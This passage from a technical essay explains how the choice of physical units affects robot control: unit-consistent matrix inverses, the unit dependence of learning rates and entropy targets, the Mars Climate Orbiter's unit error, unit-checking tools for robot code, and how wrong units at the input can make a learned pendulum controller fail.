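| kilometre | 0.001 | 0.000001 rad/s | 1 m/s |
| metre | 1 | 0.5 rad/s | 0.5 m/s |
| centimetre | 100 | 0.9999 rad/s | 0.0001 m/s |

The tip moves at the right speed in all three cases, but the slider produces all of the motion when lengths are in kilometres and almost none when they are in centimetres. This happens because the expression a² + 1 adds a bare number to an area, so the 1 is a hidden constant equal to one square kilometre, metre or centimetre, depending on the unit.

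A designer could make this constant explicit by minimizing L²ω² + ṡ² with L = 1 metre, which becomes 100 when the other lengths are in centimetres. The result is then the same in any units. But the designer still has to choose L, which sets how heavily turning counts relative to sliding, much like the ratio of two reward weights. Demby's, Uhlmann and DeSouza (2023), in *Choosing the Correct Generalized Inverse for the Numerical Solution*, object that such weights only add another arbitrary choice.

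### The unit-consistent and mixed inverses

The *unit-consistent inverse* does not require choosing L. It rescales the rows and columns of the Jacobian until the nonzero entries in each row and each column multiply to 1 or −1. It then takes the Moore–Penrose inverse of the rescaled matrix and undoes the rescaling. In the example, the Jacobian (a, 1) becomes (1, 1), which gives ω = v/(2a) and ṡ = v/2. Turning and sliding each contribute half of the tip's speed, whatever the units.

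In *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems*, Zhang and Uhlmann (2018) simulated a robot arm that moves in a plane and has two rotating joints and one sliding joint. The tip had to move diagonally for a tenth of a second, and the software updated the joint speeds every millisecond. With the Moore–Penrose inverse, the arm followed the path when lengths were in metres but not when they were in centimetres. With the unit-consistent inverse, the motion was smooth and identical in both units.

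The starting position made the problem worse. The two rotating joints push the tip in nearly the same direction there, so without the slider they must turn fast in opposite directions to produce the required motion. In centimetres, the slider's speed is a large number, so the Moore–Penrose inverse assigns it little of the motion. From the published geometry, the first joint should start at 0.49 radians per second when lengths are in metres and at 18.6 when they are in centimetres. The failure therefore shows only what a change of units can do near such a position. Updating ten times as often kept the tip on its path in centimetres, but the second joint ended at 38 degrees instead of 29.

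(The paper's text gives the first joint's speed in the successful run as about 30 radians per second. Its table says degrees per second, which must be right, because the joint turned by only 2.6 degrees in a tenth of a second.)

The unit-consistent inverse has a different weakness, because its result depends on the direction of the coordinate axes. For a rover's position on the ground, the x and y coordinates share a unit, but the direction of x is arbitrary. The Moore–Penrose inverse doesn't have this problem, since rotating the axes doesn't change Euclidean lengths. The *mixed inverse* applies the unit-consistent inverse to one group of variables and the Moore–Penrose inverse to the other.

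Zhang and Uhlmann compared all three inverses on a simulated rover with an arm that turns and extends. The turning speed of the arm, in radians per second, was:

| Inverse | Metres | Centimetres | Centimetres, axes rotated by 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore–Penrose | −0.685 | −1.818 | −1.818 |
| unit-consistent | −1.212 | −1.212 | −1.455 |
| mixed | −1.818 | −1.818 | −1.818 |

Only the mixed inverse gives the same answer in every column, but its motion isn't necessarily the best. It extends the arm at 2.7 metres per second, about three times as fast as the Moore–Penrose solution, while driving the rover backwards at half a metre per second. A designer who cares about wear or energy might prefer an explicit weight such as L.

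Demby's and colleagues ran larger tests, with 1,000 random motions per arm. On a three-joint arm similar to Zhang and Uhlmann's, the Moore–Penrose inverse solved every motion when lengths were in metres but only 76 to 78 percent when they were in millimetres, depending on how the software computed the Jacobian. With that inverse, only about a tenth of the motions followed the same path in all four length units. The mixed inverse, which is the same as the unit-consistent one for this arm, solved every motion in all four units, and each motion followed the same path whatever the unit.

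On a seven-joint arm without sliders, the Moore–Penrose inverse gave identical paths in every unit, as expected, since all the joint speeds are in radians per second. But a common variant, the damped inverse, gave identical paths in only 15 to 28 percent of motions. Damping adds a constant to the matrix to keep joint speeds moderate, and that constant has an implicit unit.

One of their results is hard to explain. On two other robot arms, using the unit-consistent inverse alone produced paths that changed with the length unit, even though the inverse's algebra rules this out if only the units change. Some other part of the solver may have depended on the unit.

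Demby's and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing the groups. If a rotating joint comes before a slider and their axes aren't parallel, both joints belong in the unit-consistent group. The software has to keep checking the axes, because they can become parallel as the arm moves.

A companion study, *Achieving Unit-Consistent Pseudo-Inverse-based Path-Planning for Redundant Incommensurate Robotic Manipulators* (Demby's, Uhlmann and DeSouza, 2023), compared six planning methods for robots that trace a given path. With the Moore–Penrose inverse, one method that corrects its own errors traced a circle with an average error of 0.00 millimetres when lengths were in metres and 913 millimetres when they were in millimetres. With the mixed inverse, its error was 0.00 millimetres in every unit. Under a constant disturbance, however, a method without error correction missed the circle by an average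 of 1.8 metres in every unit when it used the mixed inverse. With the Moore–Penrose inverse and lengths in millimetres, it happened to miss by only 0.43 metres.

All of these results come from simulations, and Uhlmann, who developed the unit-consistent and mixed inverses, is an author of all three papers.

### Gradient steps

Learning algorithms have the same problem when they change a policy's parameters. *Gradient descent* computes how much a loss, the quantity to be reduced, changes per unit of each parameter. It multiplies this gradient by a learning rate to get the step, which is the change in the parameter. If the loss is a pure number and a parameter has the unit U, the gradient has the unit 1/U. The step must have the unit U, so the learning rate must have the unit U². A policy whose parameters have different units therefore needs a different learning rate for each parameter, but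 most programs use one number for all of them.

The balancing controller τ = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇ has two parameters to learn, k₁ and k₂. If the programmer switches the angular speed θ̇ from radians to degrees per second but leaves the angle in radians, the number for θ̇ becomes 57.3 times as large, and the number for k₂ must shrink by the same factor to give the same torque. The gradient for k₂ grows by a factor of 57.3, and so does the learning step. A step of a given size in the new number also has 57.3 times the physical effect. In physical terms, k₂ therefore changes about 3,283 times as fast as before, while k₁ learns at the old rate.

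Zeiler's *ADADELTA* (2012) examined the units of several methods. Momentum, which averages recent gradients, has the same problem as plain gradient descent. Adagrad divides each gradient by a measure of the size of earlier gradients, so its step has no unit. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) repeats the analysis and describes Adam, now a standard method. Adam divides by the root of averaged squared gradients, so its step has no unit either. Newton's method divides the gradient by the second derivative, whose unit is 1/U², so its step has the correct unit, the parameter's unit U.

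| Method | Unit the learning rate needs | Physical step in k₂ after switching to degrees |
|---|---|---|
| gradient descent, momentum | U² | 3,283 times as large |
| Adagrad, Adam | U | 57.3 times as large |
| Newton, natural gradient | none | unchanged |

(The last column leaves out the small constants that some of these methods add to avoid dividing by zero.)

ADADELTA multiplies Adagrad's ratio by the typical size of recent parameter changes, which gives the update the same unit as the parameters. *Physics-based Deep Learning* (2021) notes that methods that approximate Newton's can use a pure number as their step size. But Newton's method needs a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, which is impractical for large networks. *Asymptotic behaviour of learning rates in Armijo's condition* (2020) notes that Newton's method can also increase the loss, and shows that plain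 gradient descent has the correct unit too if the learning rate is proportional to 1/L, where L is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient can change. Since L is a single number, this works only if all the parameters share a unit.

The *natural gradient* measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities of the policy's actions, instead of by the Euclidean length of the parameter change. These probabilities don't depend on which unit the programmer chooses for k₂, so the step has the correct unit for every parameter. The method requires inverting a matrix, and programs often add a damping constant to the matrix first. This constant brings back a hidden unit, as it does in the damped inverse for robot arms.

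Gradient descent depends on the choice of units much as the Moore–Penrose inverse does. According to *Unnatural Algorithms in Machine Learning* (2023), it takes the same path after a rotation or shift of the parameter coordinates, but not after a general change of coordinates. Changing the unit of one parameter can alter the path because it rescales a single axis, which is neither a rotation nor a shift.

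### Exploration noise and entropy

A reinforcement learning algorithm has to try different actions, and a simple way to do this is to add random noise of equal size to each one. When the actions are of different kinds, such as sliding and turning, the choice of units then determines how much the robot explores with each. On the rail and rod from the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 changes the tip's velocity by 0.1 metres per second through each joint when the units are metres and radians. If the slider's motion is measured in centimetres instead, the same noise changes its velocity by only 0.001 metres per second, so the robot explores almost entirely by turning the rod.

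Other algorithms directly reward *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a random choice is. For an action a with probability density p(a), the differential entropy is −∫ p ln p da. If the action is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width w, its entropy is ln w. Making the unit k times smaller multiplies the action's numerical value by k, divides the density by k, and adds ln k to the entropy. With several actions, each one rescaled this way adds its own ln k.

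*Decoupling regularization from the action space* (Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon, 2024) argues that a robot's best policy should not change when its acceleration is expressed in feet per minute squared instead of metres per second squared. But the conversion makes the numbers about 11,800 times as large, which raises the policy's entropy by 9.4 for each acceleration it chooses.

The choice of units matters for *soft actor-critic*, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The algorithm maximizes reward plus entropy, with the entropy multiplied by a weight called the *temperature*. A later version adjusts the temperature until the policy's entropy reaches a target. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) sets this target to −1 per action, or −6 for the six motors of HalfCheetah. The algorithm keeps each action between −1 and 1, so the entropy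 per action can be at most ln 2, or 0.69. *TAAC* (2021) calculates that a target of −1 is equivalent to spreading the action evenly over 18.4 percent of its range.

Without this normalization, the meaning of the target depends on the unit. The table shows a motor limited to 5 newton-metres in each direction:

| Action in | Width of the range | Highest possible entropy | Share of the range for a target of −1 |
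|---|---|---|---|
| kilonewton-metres | 0.01 | −4.6 | impossible |
| newton-metres | 10 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| fraction of the limit | 2 | 0.7 | 18.4% |
| newton-millimetres | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.004% |

In newton-millimetres the policy has almost no exploration left, and in kilonewton-metres no policy can reach the target. Mohammadpour and colleagues use the same range, from −0.005 to 0.005, to show that the temperature then grows without limit. The robot would end up acting at random, because the entropy would outweigh any reward. (They give the highest entropy as −2, which is the logarithm to base 10. The natural logarithm is −4.6, and their conclusion still holds.)

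The solution is to define the target entropy relative to the action range. *TAAC* specifies the share of the range directly. Mohammadpour and colleagues set the target between the highest entropy and the lowest entropy that a sensible policy should have. A change of units that multiplies actions by k adds ln k to both, so the target shifts by the same amount.

A fixed temperature doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because changing units shifts the entropy, which adds a constant to the reward at every step. This makes no difference if the task never ends, but if episodes can end early, it changes how much the robot gains by prolonging them. With a temperature of 0.25 and six torques, switching from newton-metres to newton-millimetres adds 0.25 × 6 × ln 1000, or 10.4, to the reward for each step.

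*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), another widely used algorithm, avoids this. It divides the probability density that the new policy gives an action by the density under the old policy, and removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1. Changing units divides both densities by k, so the ratio stays the same. Many PPO programs also reward entropy, but they usually add it to the training objective instead of the reward at each step, so the ln k from the change of units is a constant that doesn't affect the gradient.

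### Effects that remain after normalization

Normalizing observations and actions keeps the choice between metres and centimetres from affecting the network's gradient steps, the noise or the entropy target. Gradient steps still depend on the choice of units for parameters that have physical units, such as k₂ or a friction coefficient that the algorithm estimates during training. The inverse of the Jacobian also still depends on the choice of units, because it works on physical joint speeds after the policy has chosen a hand velocity.

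Normalized actions also depend on the motor. An entropy target of −1 spreads the torque over 1.8 newton-metres with a motor limited to 5 newton-metres and over 3.7 with one twice as strong, although the pendulum needs the same torque in both cases.

The time step also affects exploration. If the controller draws new noise at every step, the random pushes partly cancel, and their combined effect on the machine's speed over a fixed time is proportional to √Δt. Raising the control rate from 10 to 50 steps per second without changing the noise therefore reduces this effect by a factor of 2.2.

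Rewards keep their original scale when only observations and actions are normalized. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes each plain policy-gradient step 10 times as large. Adam cancels most of this effect, and PPO programs commonly cancel it by normalizing the estimated benefit of each action. But many algorithms also train a network to predict future reward, and its squared error grows by a factor of 100. If that network shares weights and an objective with the policy, the prediction error counts for far more than before.

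A fixed temperature is especially sensitive to the reward scale because it has the same unit as the reward. In soft Q-learning, an algorithm for choosing among separate options, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is the total reward expected after the action and T is the temperature. If one of two actions has a Q higher by 1 and T is 0.25, the policy picks that action 98 percent of the time. Dividing all rewards by 10 lowers this to 60 percent. Adjusting the temperature to an entropy target compensates for the change, but the adjustment takes time.

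Mohammadpour and colleagues tested soft Q-learning on an n-dimensional grid, where each step carries a penalty of 1 and moves the agent forward or back along one dimension. At a temperature of 0.4, the time to reach the goal became very large when n was more than 6. This is because choosing at random among the 2n moves earns an entropy bonus of 0.4 ln(2n) per step, which is 0.99 for six dimensions and 1.06 for seven, so from seven dimensions on, the bonus for wandering at random exceeds the step penalty. If the penalty were only 0.5, the bonus would exceed it even on a two-dimensional grid, which has four moves.

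One proposal is to divide the temperature by the logarithm of the number of actions, which limits the bonus to 0.4 per step in any dimension. On a set of simulated control tasks with a fixed temperature of 0.25, the corresponding change for continuous actions didn't reduce performance and often improved it. But the change doesn't remove the dependence on reward scale. If the penalty for each step of the grid task were only 0.3, the bonus would again exceed it.

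Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, split each training objective's weight into a pure number and a factor that carries the units, much as Gulati and colleagues do for jerk. They also warn that the raw length of a gradient changes with the unit, so if a program shortens gradients that exceed a fixed length, that length is another hidden constant. Their transformer, a type of network common in language models, trained stably over a sixteenfold range of learning rates. Their experiments cover language models, image models and networks that solve physics equations, but not robot controllers.

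Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, which removes a constant scale factor. But that estimate depends on how well the current policy performs. If the spread grows during training, the same physical improvement adds less to the scaled reward, and a fixed temperature makes the policy more random.

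## Unit errors in control software and the checks that catch them

The algorithms in the previous section can go wrong even if the programmer converts every number correctly. A missing conversion is a simpler mistake, and one caused NASA to lose a spacecraft in 1999.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA built the Mars Climate Orbiter as the first interplanetary weather satellite. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning flywheels. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar array built up momentum in the wheels, and thrusters had to fire regularly to remove it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. After each firing, the spacecraft sent data to a program on Earth, and navigators used the program's output to track the trajectory (NASA, 2009).

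NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a program called SM_FORCES. The program wrote the impulse (force multiplied by time) of each thruster firing to a file in pound-force seconds. The file's specification required newton-seconds, and the navigation software read the numbers in those units. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 44.5 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 10. The navigators therefore accounted for less than a quarter of each push.

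The firings were also 10 to 14 times as frequent as the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft once a day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel, but they dropped the plan and the navigators never heard about it. Over the nine-month flight, the small errors added up. The navigators aimed for a first pass 226 kilometres above Mars. During the last week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. NASA later calculated that the spacecraft had passed at 57 kilometres, below the 80-kilometre minimum it could survive.

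The error was hard to detect from Earth. Navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from Earth. These thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line, so the shift captured little of their effect.

But there were other chances to find the error. In the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, spoke of "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The developers of SM_FORCES did not properly use the file specification when they wrote and tested the program, and apparently nobody tested it from end to end. Format errors then made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within a week of the repair, in April 1999, the team could see that the files underestimated the effect of the firings, but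 they relied on e-mail instead of the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The spacecraft's software calculated the effect of the same firings correctly, in metric units, and sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth, but the navigators didn't know about these data until long after launch. According to NASA, comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem.

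The mistake was in the file that passed between the programs. The specification gave the right unit, but it was written for people, and apparently no software checked the file against it. A check of dimensions would have missed the error, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both have the dimension M L T⁻¹. Checking each program separately would also have missed it if each one used its own units consistently.

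### Declaring units in the code

The most direct way to prevent unit errors is to declare the unit of each variable and let a program check the calculations. Hills, Chen and Roşu (2008) describe such a checker for C programs. One of their examples calculates an electron's energy after it passes through a material. The code divides a thickness in metres by a value in square metres per kilogram and passes the result to an exponential function. The result is in kilograms per metre, but the argument of an exponential must be a pure number, so the checker reports an error. A person still has to find out whether the formula or one of the declarations is wrong.

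Some languages and libraries make the unit part of a variable's type, so that a program with inconsistent units doesn't compile. F# has this built in, and the Boost.Units library adds it to C++. But programmers have to change every variable that appears in a calculation with units, and few do. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) examined 213 open-source robot systems and found that three used Boost.Units and none used a language with built-in units.

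Many tools for checking units already exist. *The Next 700 Unit Checkers* (2018) counted 82 unit libraries, 38 of them updated in the previous two years, and concluded that too much effort was duplicated and too little code was shared.

Botta and Jansson had a similar experience with climate modellers. For more than ten years they recommended functional programming languages, which can express very precise types, and convinced hardly anyone. They think one reason is that these languages usually require distinctions that don't matter to a modeller but treat a length and a time as the same kind of number. In one of their examples, about the temperature of water in a vessel, a four-line derivation takes nine lines once the types of all the functions are explicit. Their own language, published in 2026, includes dimensions in its types. They hope it will eventually help programmers write formulas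 as well as check them. Given a mass m and an acceleration a, for example, it should be able to derive that a force can only be a pure number times m a.

### Inferring units from existing robot code

Since most programmers don't declare units, researchers have tried to infer them. Kate, Ore and colleagues (2018), in *phys*, give an example of what they look for. A robot's code is supposed to calculate a distance from its components err_x and err_y, but the programmer typed a plus sign instead of a multiplication sign:

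`err_d = sqrt(err_x * err_x + err_y + err_y)`

The code compiles even though it adds metres to square metres. If the components are 3 and 4 metres, it returns 4.1 metres instead of 5, which might pass for a measurement error. If they are 3 and −4 metres, it returns 1 metre, although the correct result is still 5.

Ore and colleagues built a tool called Phriky-units that finds unit errors without requiring programmers to declare units. It works on programs for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which parts of a robot's software exchange standard messages. For instance, the message that reports a robot's motion has a field for speed in metres per second. Ore and colleagues spent three to four days listing the units of 246 such quantities, and the list works for every program that uses these messages. The tool follows the known units through the code and reports an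 inconsistency if the code adds or compares quantities with different units, or assigns different units to the same variable.

The tool found inconsistencies in 11 percent of the 213 systems, which total 934,124 lines. When all the units in an expression were known, 40 of the tool's 46 reports were correct. All six false alarms came from hand-written vector products, in which programmers multiply lengths and deliberately store the resulting area as a coordinate. When the units of some factor were unknown, only 64 of 171 reports were correct, mainly because many variables and constants had units that weren't in the list.

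Most of the correct reports concerned variables that held different units at different times, which can be untidy but harmless. Only 14 concerned the addition of quantities with different units. One was in a motion planner that added squared forces to squared torques, the same kind of sum that makes the Moore–Penrose inverse depend on the choice of units. Ore and colleagues showed eight of the inconsistencies to ten people from six robotics laboratories, who judged them problematic in 56 percent of cases, possibly problematic in 34 percent and harmless in 10 percent.

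Phriky-units cannot infer much about variables that have no connection to a ROS message. Phys, which Kate and colleagues developed next, also uses clues such as variable names. A variable called linearSpeedXMps_ is probably a speed in metres per second, and one that the code compares with π is probably an angle in radians. Phys gives each clue a probability, such as 0.7 for a name and 0.95 for an assignment from another variable, and combines them to find the most likely unit. In 30 files it inferred units for 783 variables, against 302 for Phriky-units, and about 92 percent of its units were correct.

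One error that only Phys found was in a mobile robot's wheel controller. The code subtracted the measured turning speed of a wheel, in radians per second, from a target in metres per second. For a robot with wheels of 0.1 metres radius to move at 1 metre per second, the wheels have to turn at 10 radians per second, but this controller aimed for 1. The wheels turned in the right direction, only too slowly. Kate and colleagues point out that engineers often respond to such a symptom by making the motor controller more sensitive, which can make the robot unstable. (They also write that the error isn't apparent with smaller wheels. The opposite should be true, because the target is too low by a factor equal to the radius in metres.)

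Phys treats centimetres and metres as the same unit, so it can't detect a missing conversion like the orbiter's. Taylor, Wang and colleagues (2022) closed this gap with SA4U, a tool that records each unit's scale as well as its dimension. They tested it on ArduPilot and PX4, two popular open-source drone autopilots that together have about a million lines of code. An earlier study they cite found that unit errors, defined broadly to include wrong frames of reference, made up over 10 percent of the bugs in such software, and that over 30 percent of these errors caused crashes.

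SA4U takes units from the definitions of the messages that a drone exchanges with its pilot's computer. Over 450 fields in these definitions give distances in metres, and 35 give them in centimetres. The tool also infers units from simulated flights by sampling the autopilot's variables once a second and comparing them with simulator quantities whose units are known. A variable that always has about the same value as the altitude in metres is probably in metres, and one that is always about 100 times as large is probably in centimetres.

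An older ArduPilot bug shows what SA4U is designed to detect. To predict how far the drone would be from an obstacle after a certain time, the code subtracted a distance in metres from one in centimetres, then converted the result to metres. Suppose the obstacle was 20 metres away vertically and the gap was closing at 4 metres per second. After five seconds the gap would be zero, but the code would have calculated (2,000 − 20)/100, or 19.8 metres.

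SA4U found 14 previously unknown errors in the two autopilots. It also found five of the six known errors that Taylor and colleagues tested it on. Two of the 14 new errors concerned the scale of a unit, including one in which a GPS driver failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Most of the other 12 involved frames of reference, which the next section covers.

The table compares how often the three tools were right:

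| Tool | Code | Reports | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-units, all units known | 213 systems | 46 | 40 | 13% |
| Phriky-units, some unknown | 213 systems | 171 | 64 | 63% |
| Phys | 90 files | 246 | 210 | 15% |
| SA4U | 5 files | 32 | 20 | 38% |

These rates aren't directly comparable. Kate and colleagues chose 60 of their 90 files because Phys had reported something in them, and the reports from SA4U include duplicates. In all three studies, the researchers judged their own tool's reports and could not count the errors it missed. The figures describe software from 2017 to 2022.

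In principle, such tools could also check code written by language models. The R2E system from the section on rewards trains a policy with every reward function its language model writes, without checking units first. Phys takes 1 to 28 seconds per file, much less than a training run. But these tools analyze C++ or C programs and have built-in units for particular messages, so someone would have to adapt them to the simulator's code and variables.

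### Numbers and arrays that carry their units

A program can also track units while it runs. Each quantity is stored as a number with a list of unit exponents, as in the scheme of Villar and colleagues, and the program updates or compares these lists at every calculation. This also works for data whose unit is unknown until they arrive. If the orbiter's impulse data had been labeled "pound-force seconds", the navigation software could have converted or rejected them.

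According to Taylor and colleagues, unit libraries either slow a program down or check only some kinds of expressions, and the popular open-source drone autopilots don't use them. A check at run time finds an error only when the faulty line runs. The robot may already be moving by then, so the program needs a safe way to react.

Learned controllers store their numbers in *tensors*, arrays with one or more axes. A unit-aware tensor library can attach one unit label to a whole array, so it can check a thousand torques with a single comparison. If the array code is compiled before it runs, the compiler can make this comparison. But a controller's observation usually combines an angle, an angular speed and other quantities in one array. The library must then store a unit for each position, or the programmer must keep the quantities in separate arrays until they are converted to dimensionless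 numbers.

Extending the unit labels into the network would achieve little because the weights could be given whatever units make a formula balance, as with the hidden constants in an earlier section.

### One observation on its way through a learned controller

The parts of a robot's software often come from different people. *Understanding Misconfigurations in ROS* (Canelas, Fonseca and Schmerl, 2024) analyzed 228 questions that ROS developers had asked online and sorted the underlying mistakes into 50 kinds, only 23 of which existing tools covered. The paper explains that each component relies on assumptions about the others that ROS doesn't enforce and the documentation often leaves out. When these assumptions conflict, the robot often behaves strangely without giving a useful error message.

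A learned controller adds one more component to this chain. Take pendulum A from the first section, with a mass of 1 kilogram, a length of 1 metre and a motor limited to 5 newton-metres. Its angle sensor divides a full turn into 4,096 counts. Suppose that a network has learned to balance it roughly according to

τ = −20.05 sin θ − 6.33 θ̇,

with the result limited to what the motor can do. Near the upright position, this is practically the optimal linear controller from the section on transfer. Like many networks, it receives the angle as a sine and a cosine, which avoids a jump in the numbers after a full turn. The table follows a single reading of 57 counts, which is a lean of 5 degrees, while the pendulum is momentarily at rest:

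| Stage | Result | Unit | What a checker can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensor | 57 | counts | the unit, if someone has declared the size of a count |
| sensor driver and message | 0.0874 | rad | the unit in the message definition |
| normalization | 0.0873, 0.996 and 0 | none | the units of the message and of the stored statistics |
| network | −0.35 | none | only pure numbers |
| action scaling | −1.75 | N·m | the unit of the stored torque limit |
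| motor driver | −3.5 | A | the unit, if someone has declared the motor's torque per ampere |

(The three normalized numbers are the sine, the cosine and the angular speed divided by 3 radians per second. The motor in this example produces 0.5 newton-metres per ampere.)

A checker can follow the units up to the normalization step. Inside the network, every quantity is a pure number, so no sum can mix units. The software then multiplies the network's output by 5 newton-metres, so the result has the correct unit for a torque whatever the network received. A checker that examines only the code between the network and the motor will therefore accept a command computed from an angle in degrees.

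Phriky-units, a tool that infers units, treats the product of a known unit and an unknown one as unknown, because an unlabelled number might have a unit that nobody wrote down. A programmer who wants the tool to track the torque's unit through to the motor would need some way to declare that the network's output is a pure number.

### Wrong units at the input

Suppose someone replaces the sensor driver with one that reports degrees. For the same lean, the message now contains 5.01 instead of 0.0874. The normalization code still treats the number as radians and calculates a sine of −0.956 and a cosine of 0.293. These values describe a pendulum that leans 73 degrees to the other side. The balancing law asks for 19.2 newton-metres, which the software cuts to 5. Instead of pushing gently against the lean, the motor pushes with full torque in the direction in which the pendulum is already falling.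 (A network trained for the whole swing-up might choose another torque, but it would also be reacting to a lean of 73 degrees.)

Nothing in the network's inputs or output reveals the error, because the sine and cosine are valid, their squares add up to 1, and the network has seen similar values in training. But if the driver is supposed to report angles between −π and π, the software can test the raw message and reject 5.01. Leans of less than 3.14 degrees would still pass, but if the pendulum starts out hanging down, the driver would report 180 and the software would reject that value before the motor moves.

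Millimetres and metres can be confused in the same way. A wheeled robot might have a distance sensor that reaches 4 metres and a policy that has learned to drive fast in open space and slow down near walls. Suppose the distances in training had a mean of 2 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the software limits normalized values to between −5 and 5. At half a metre from a wall, the network should receive −1.5. If the sensor reports 500 millimetres and the software treats the number as metres, the normalized value is 498, which is then limited to 5. The network would receive the same value for a wall 7 metres away, so the robot drives at full speed when it is half a metre from the wall.

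The limit on normalized values makes this error harder to notice because it reduces an absurd number to a merely large one. A range test therefore has to run before the limit is applied. Testing whether the distance is between 0 and 4 would reject 500.

Range tests are much weaker against the opposite mistake, which makes values too small. Suppose the policy was trained on millimetres and the sensor reports metres. The policy then reads any distance up to 4 metres as at most 4 millimetres, which is within the permitted range of 0 to 4,000. The network always receives about −2 and behaves as if it were touching a wall. Radians in place of degrees also pass range tests, because the numbers are small. The orbiter's impulses were too small by a factor of 4.45, so they would probably have passed as well.

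Comparing two independent measurements can catch unit errors that make a value too large or too small. If the wheels have rolled 1 metre straight towards a wall, the measured distance to the wall should have dropped by about 1, not by 0.001 or 1,000. For the orbiter, this comparison should have shown the velocity changes calculated on board differing from those based on the ground file by the same factor of 4.45 after each firing.

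### Checks at the boundaries

A range test amounts to guessing the unit from the number, which is unnecessary if the message includes the unit. If the driver labels its angle "degrees" and the controller uses "radians", the software either converts the number or does not start. For a learned controller, the file that contains the trained policy should also include the units of its stored averages and standard deviations and of the torque limit in the action scaling. The software can then compare them with the units of the sensor and motor drivers once at start-up, which takes no time during control.

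A unit label can also be wrong. If SM_FORCES had simply copied "newton-seconds" from the specification into the orbiter's file, the label would have made the wrong numbers look more trustworthy, and the navigation software would still have accepted them. A label is only reliable if the software derives it from the calculation, as a type system or a quantity with exponents does, or if someone tests it against a known case. To check that the pendulum's angle is in radians, an engineer can turn the rod by hand through a quarter of a circle and see whether the value in the message changes by 1.57. An engineer can test the motor in a similar way by sending a known command and measuring the force with a gauge.

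These checks do not depend on the kind of network the controller uses. A network built to respect units, like those in the section on building unit consistency into a policy, would not have prevented the errors above. An angle is dimensionless whether it is in degrees or radians, so such a network passes 5.01 on unchanged. It handles a switch from metres to millimetres correctly only if every length, speed and torque switches too, but a faulty driver changes just one of them.

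A dimensionless controller has more inputs that can be in the wrong unit, because it needs the pendulum's mass, length and gravity to convert its output into a torque. If someone enters the length as 1,000 because the drawing is in millimetres, the multiplier m g l becomes 10,000 newton-metres instead of 10, and the controller commands 1,000 newton-metres when it should command 1. The designer of such a network has to write down the dimension of every input, and software can reuse that list to check the interfaces. But the list gives only dimensions, so it would also need to include units to catch this error.

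## Why a unit-consistent controller can still be unsafe

A controller can still make the pendulum fall even if every message carries the right unit, every conversion is correct, and the policy works only with dimensionless numbers. The Buckingham π theorem determines which dimensionless groups a policy may depend on, but it allows any function of those groups.

### The free function

Consider two laws for the pendulum, where k is a positive pure number:

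τ = −k m g l sin θ and τ = +k m g l sin θ.

Both return a torque, and both convert correctly when the units change. Inserting them into Girard's equation of motion, with θ measured from upright, gives

θ̈ = (1 − k)(g/l) sin θ and θ̈ = (1 + k)(g/l) sin θ.

With k = 2, the first law accelerates the pendulum back towards upright. If pendulum A (1 kilogram, 1 metre) starts at rest with a lean of 1 degree, it keeps swinging 1 degree to either side of upright. A damping term such as −m g l θ̇√(l/g) would bring it to rest. The second law pushes the pendulum in the direction it is already falling. From the same start, pendulum A reaches a lean of 10 degrees after 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.95 seconds if the motor is off.

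A policy in dimensionless form is unit-consistent whether or not it is safe. If π* keeps the pendulum up, −π* is just as unit-consistent but pushes the wrong way in every state. In the first section, the dimensionless form shrank the pendulum's policy table from ten million entries to 10,000. If each entry is one of 101 possible torques, the number of different tables still has about 20,000 digits, compared with about 20 million without the constraint. Unit consistency therefore excludes nearly all policies, but it doesn't distinguish safe policies from unsafe ones among those that remain.

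### Errors between quantities of the same dimension

Sign errors happen in practice. Girard's printed formula for the linear controller, for example, is missing minus signs. A wrong coefficient can do the same damage. In the first law above, k must be larger than 1 to keep the pendulum near upright. A value of 1.1 is enough, but at 0.9 the pendulum falls, though more slowly than without a motor. A designer can easily get a coefficient wrong by treating a uniform rod as if all its mass were at the end, which doubles the calculated gravity torque.

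Energy and torque have the same dimension, so a unit check won't catch a controller that uses one as the other. A common way to swing up a pendulum is to calculate how much energy it lacks and push in the direction of its motion. Suppose a pendulum hanging still has 20 joules less than it would have at rest at the top. If a programmer sends this difference, −20, directly to the motor as a torque, the motor applies its limit of 5 newton-metres, always in the same direction. Without friction, the pendulum swings back and forth between the bottom and about 64 degrees and never reaches the top.

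Angles cause trouble because they are dimensionless, as with the sensor in the previous section that reports degrees instead of radians. Frequencies have a similar problem because oscillations per second and radians per second both reduce to 1/s. Pendulum A's natural frequency is 0.50 oscillations per second, or 3.16 radians per second. A controller that divides θ̇ by 0.50 instead of 3.16 gets a dimensionless speed 6.3 times too large and brakes far too hard.

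A controller can compute the correct torques and send them to the wrong joints. Suppose an arm has two 1-metre links, stretched out horizontally, with a 1-kilogram mass at the end of each. To hold the arm still, the shoulder motor needs about 30 newton-metres and the elbow motor needs about 10. If the controller swaps the two commands, both are still in newton-metres, but the shoulder drops and the elbow folds upwards.

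### Vectors in different frames of reference

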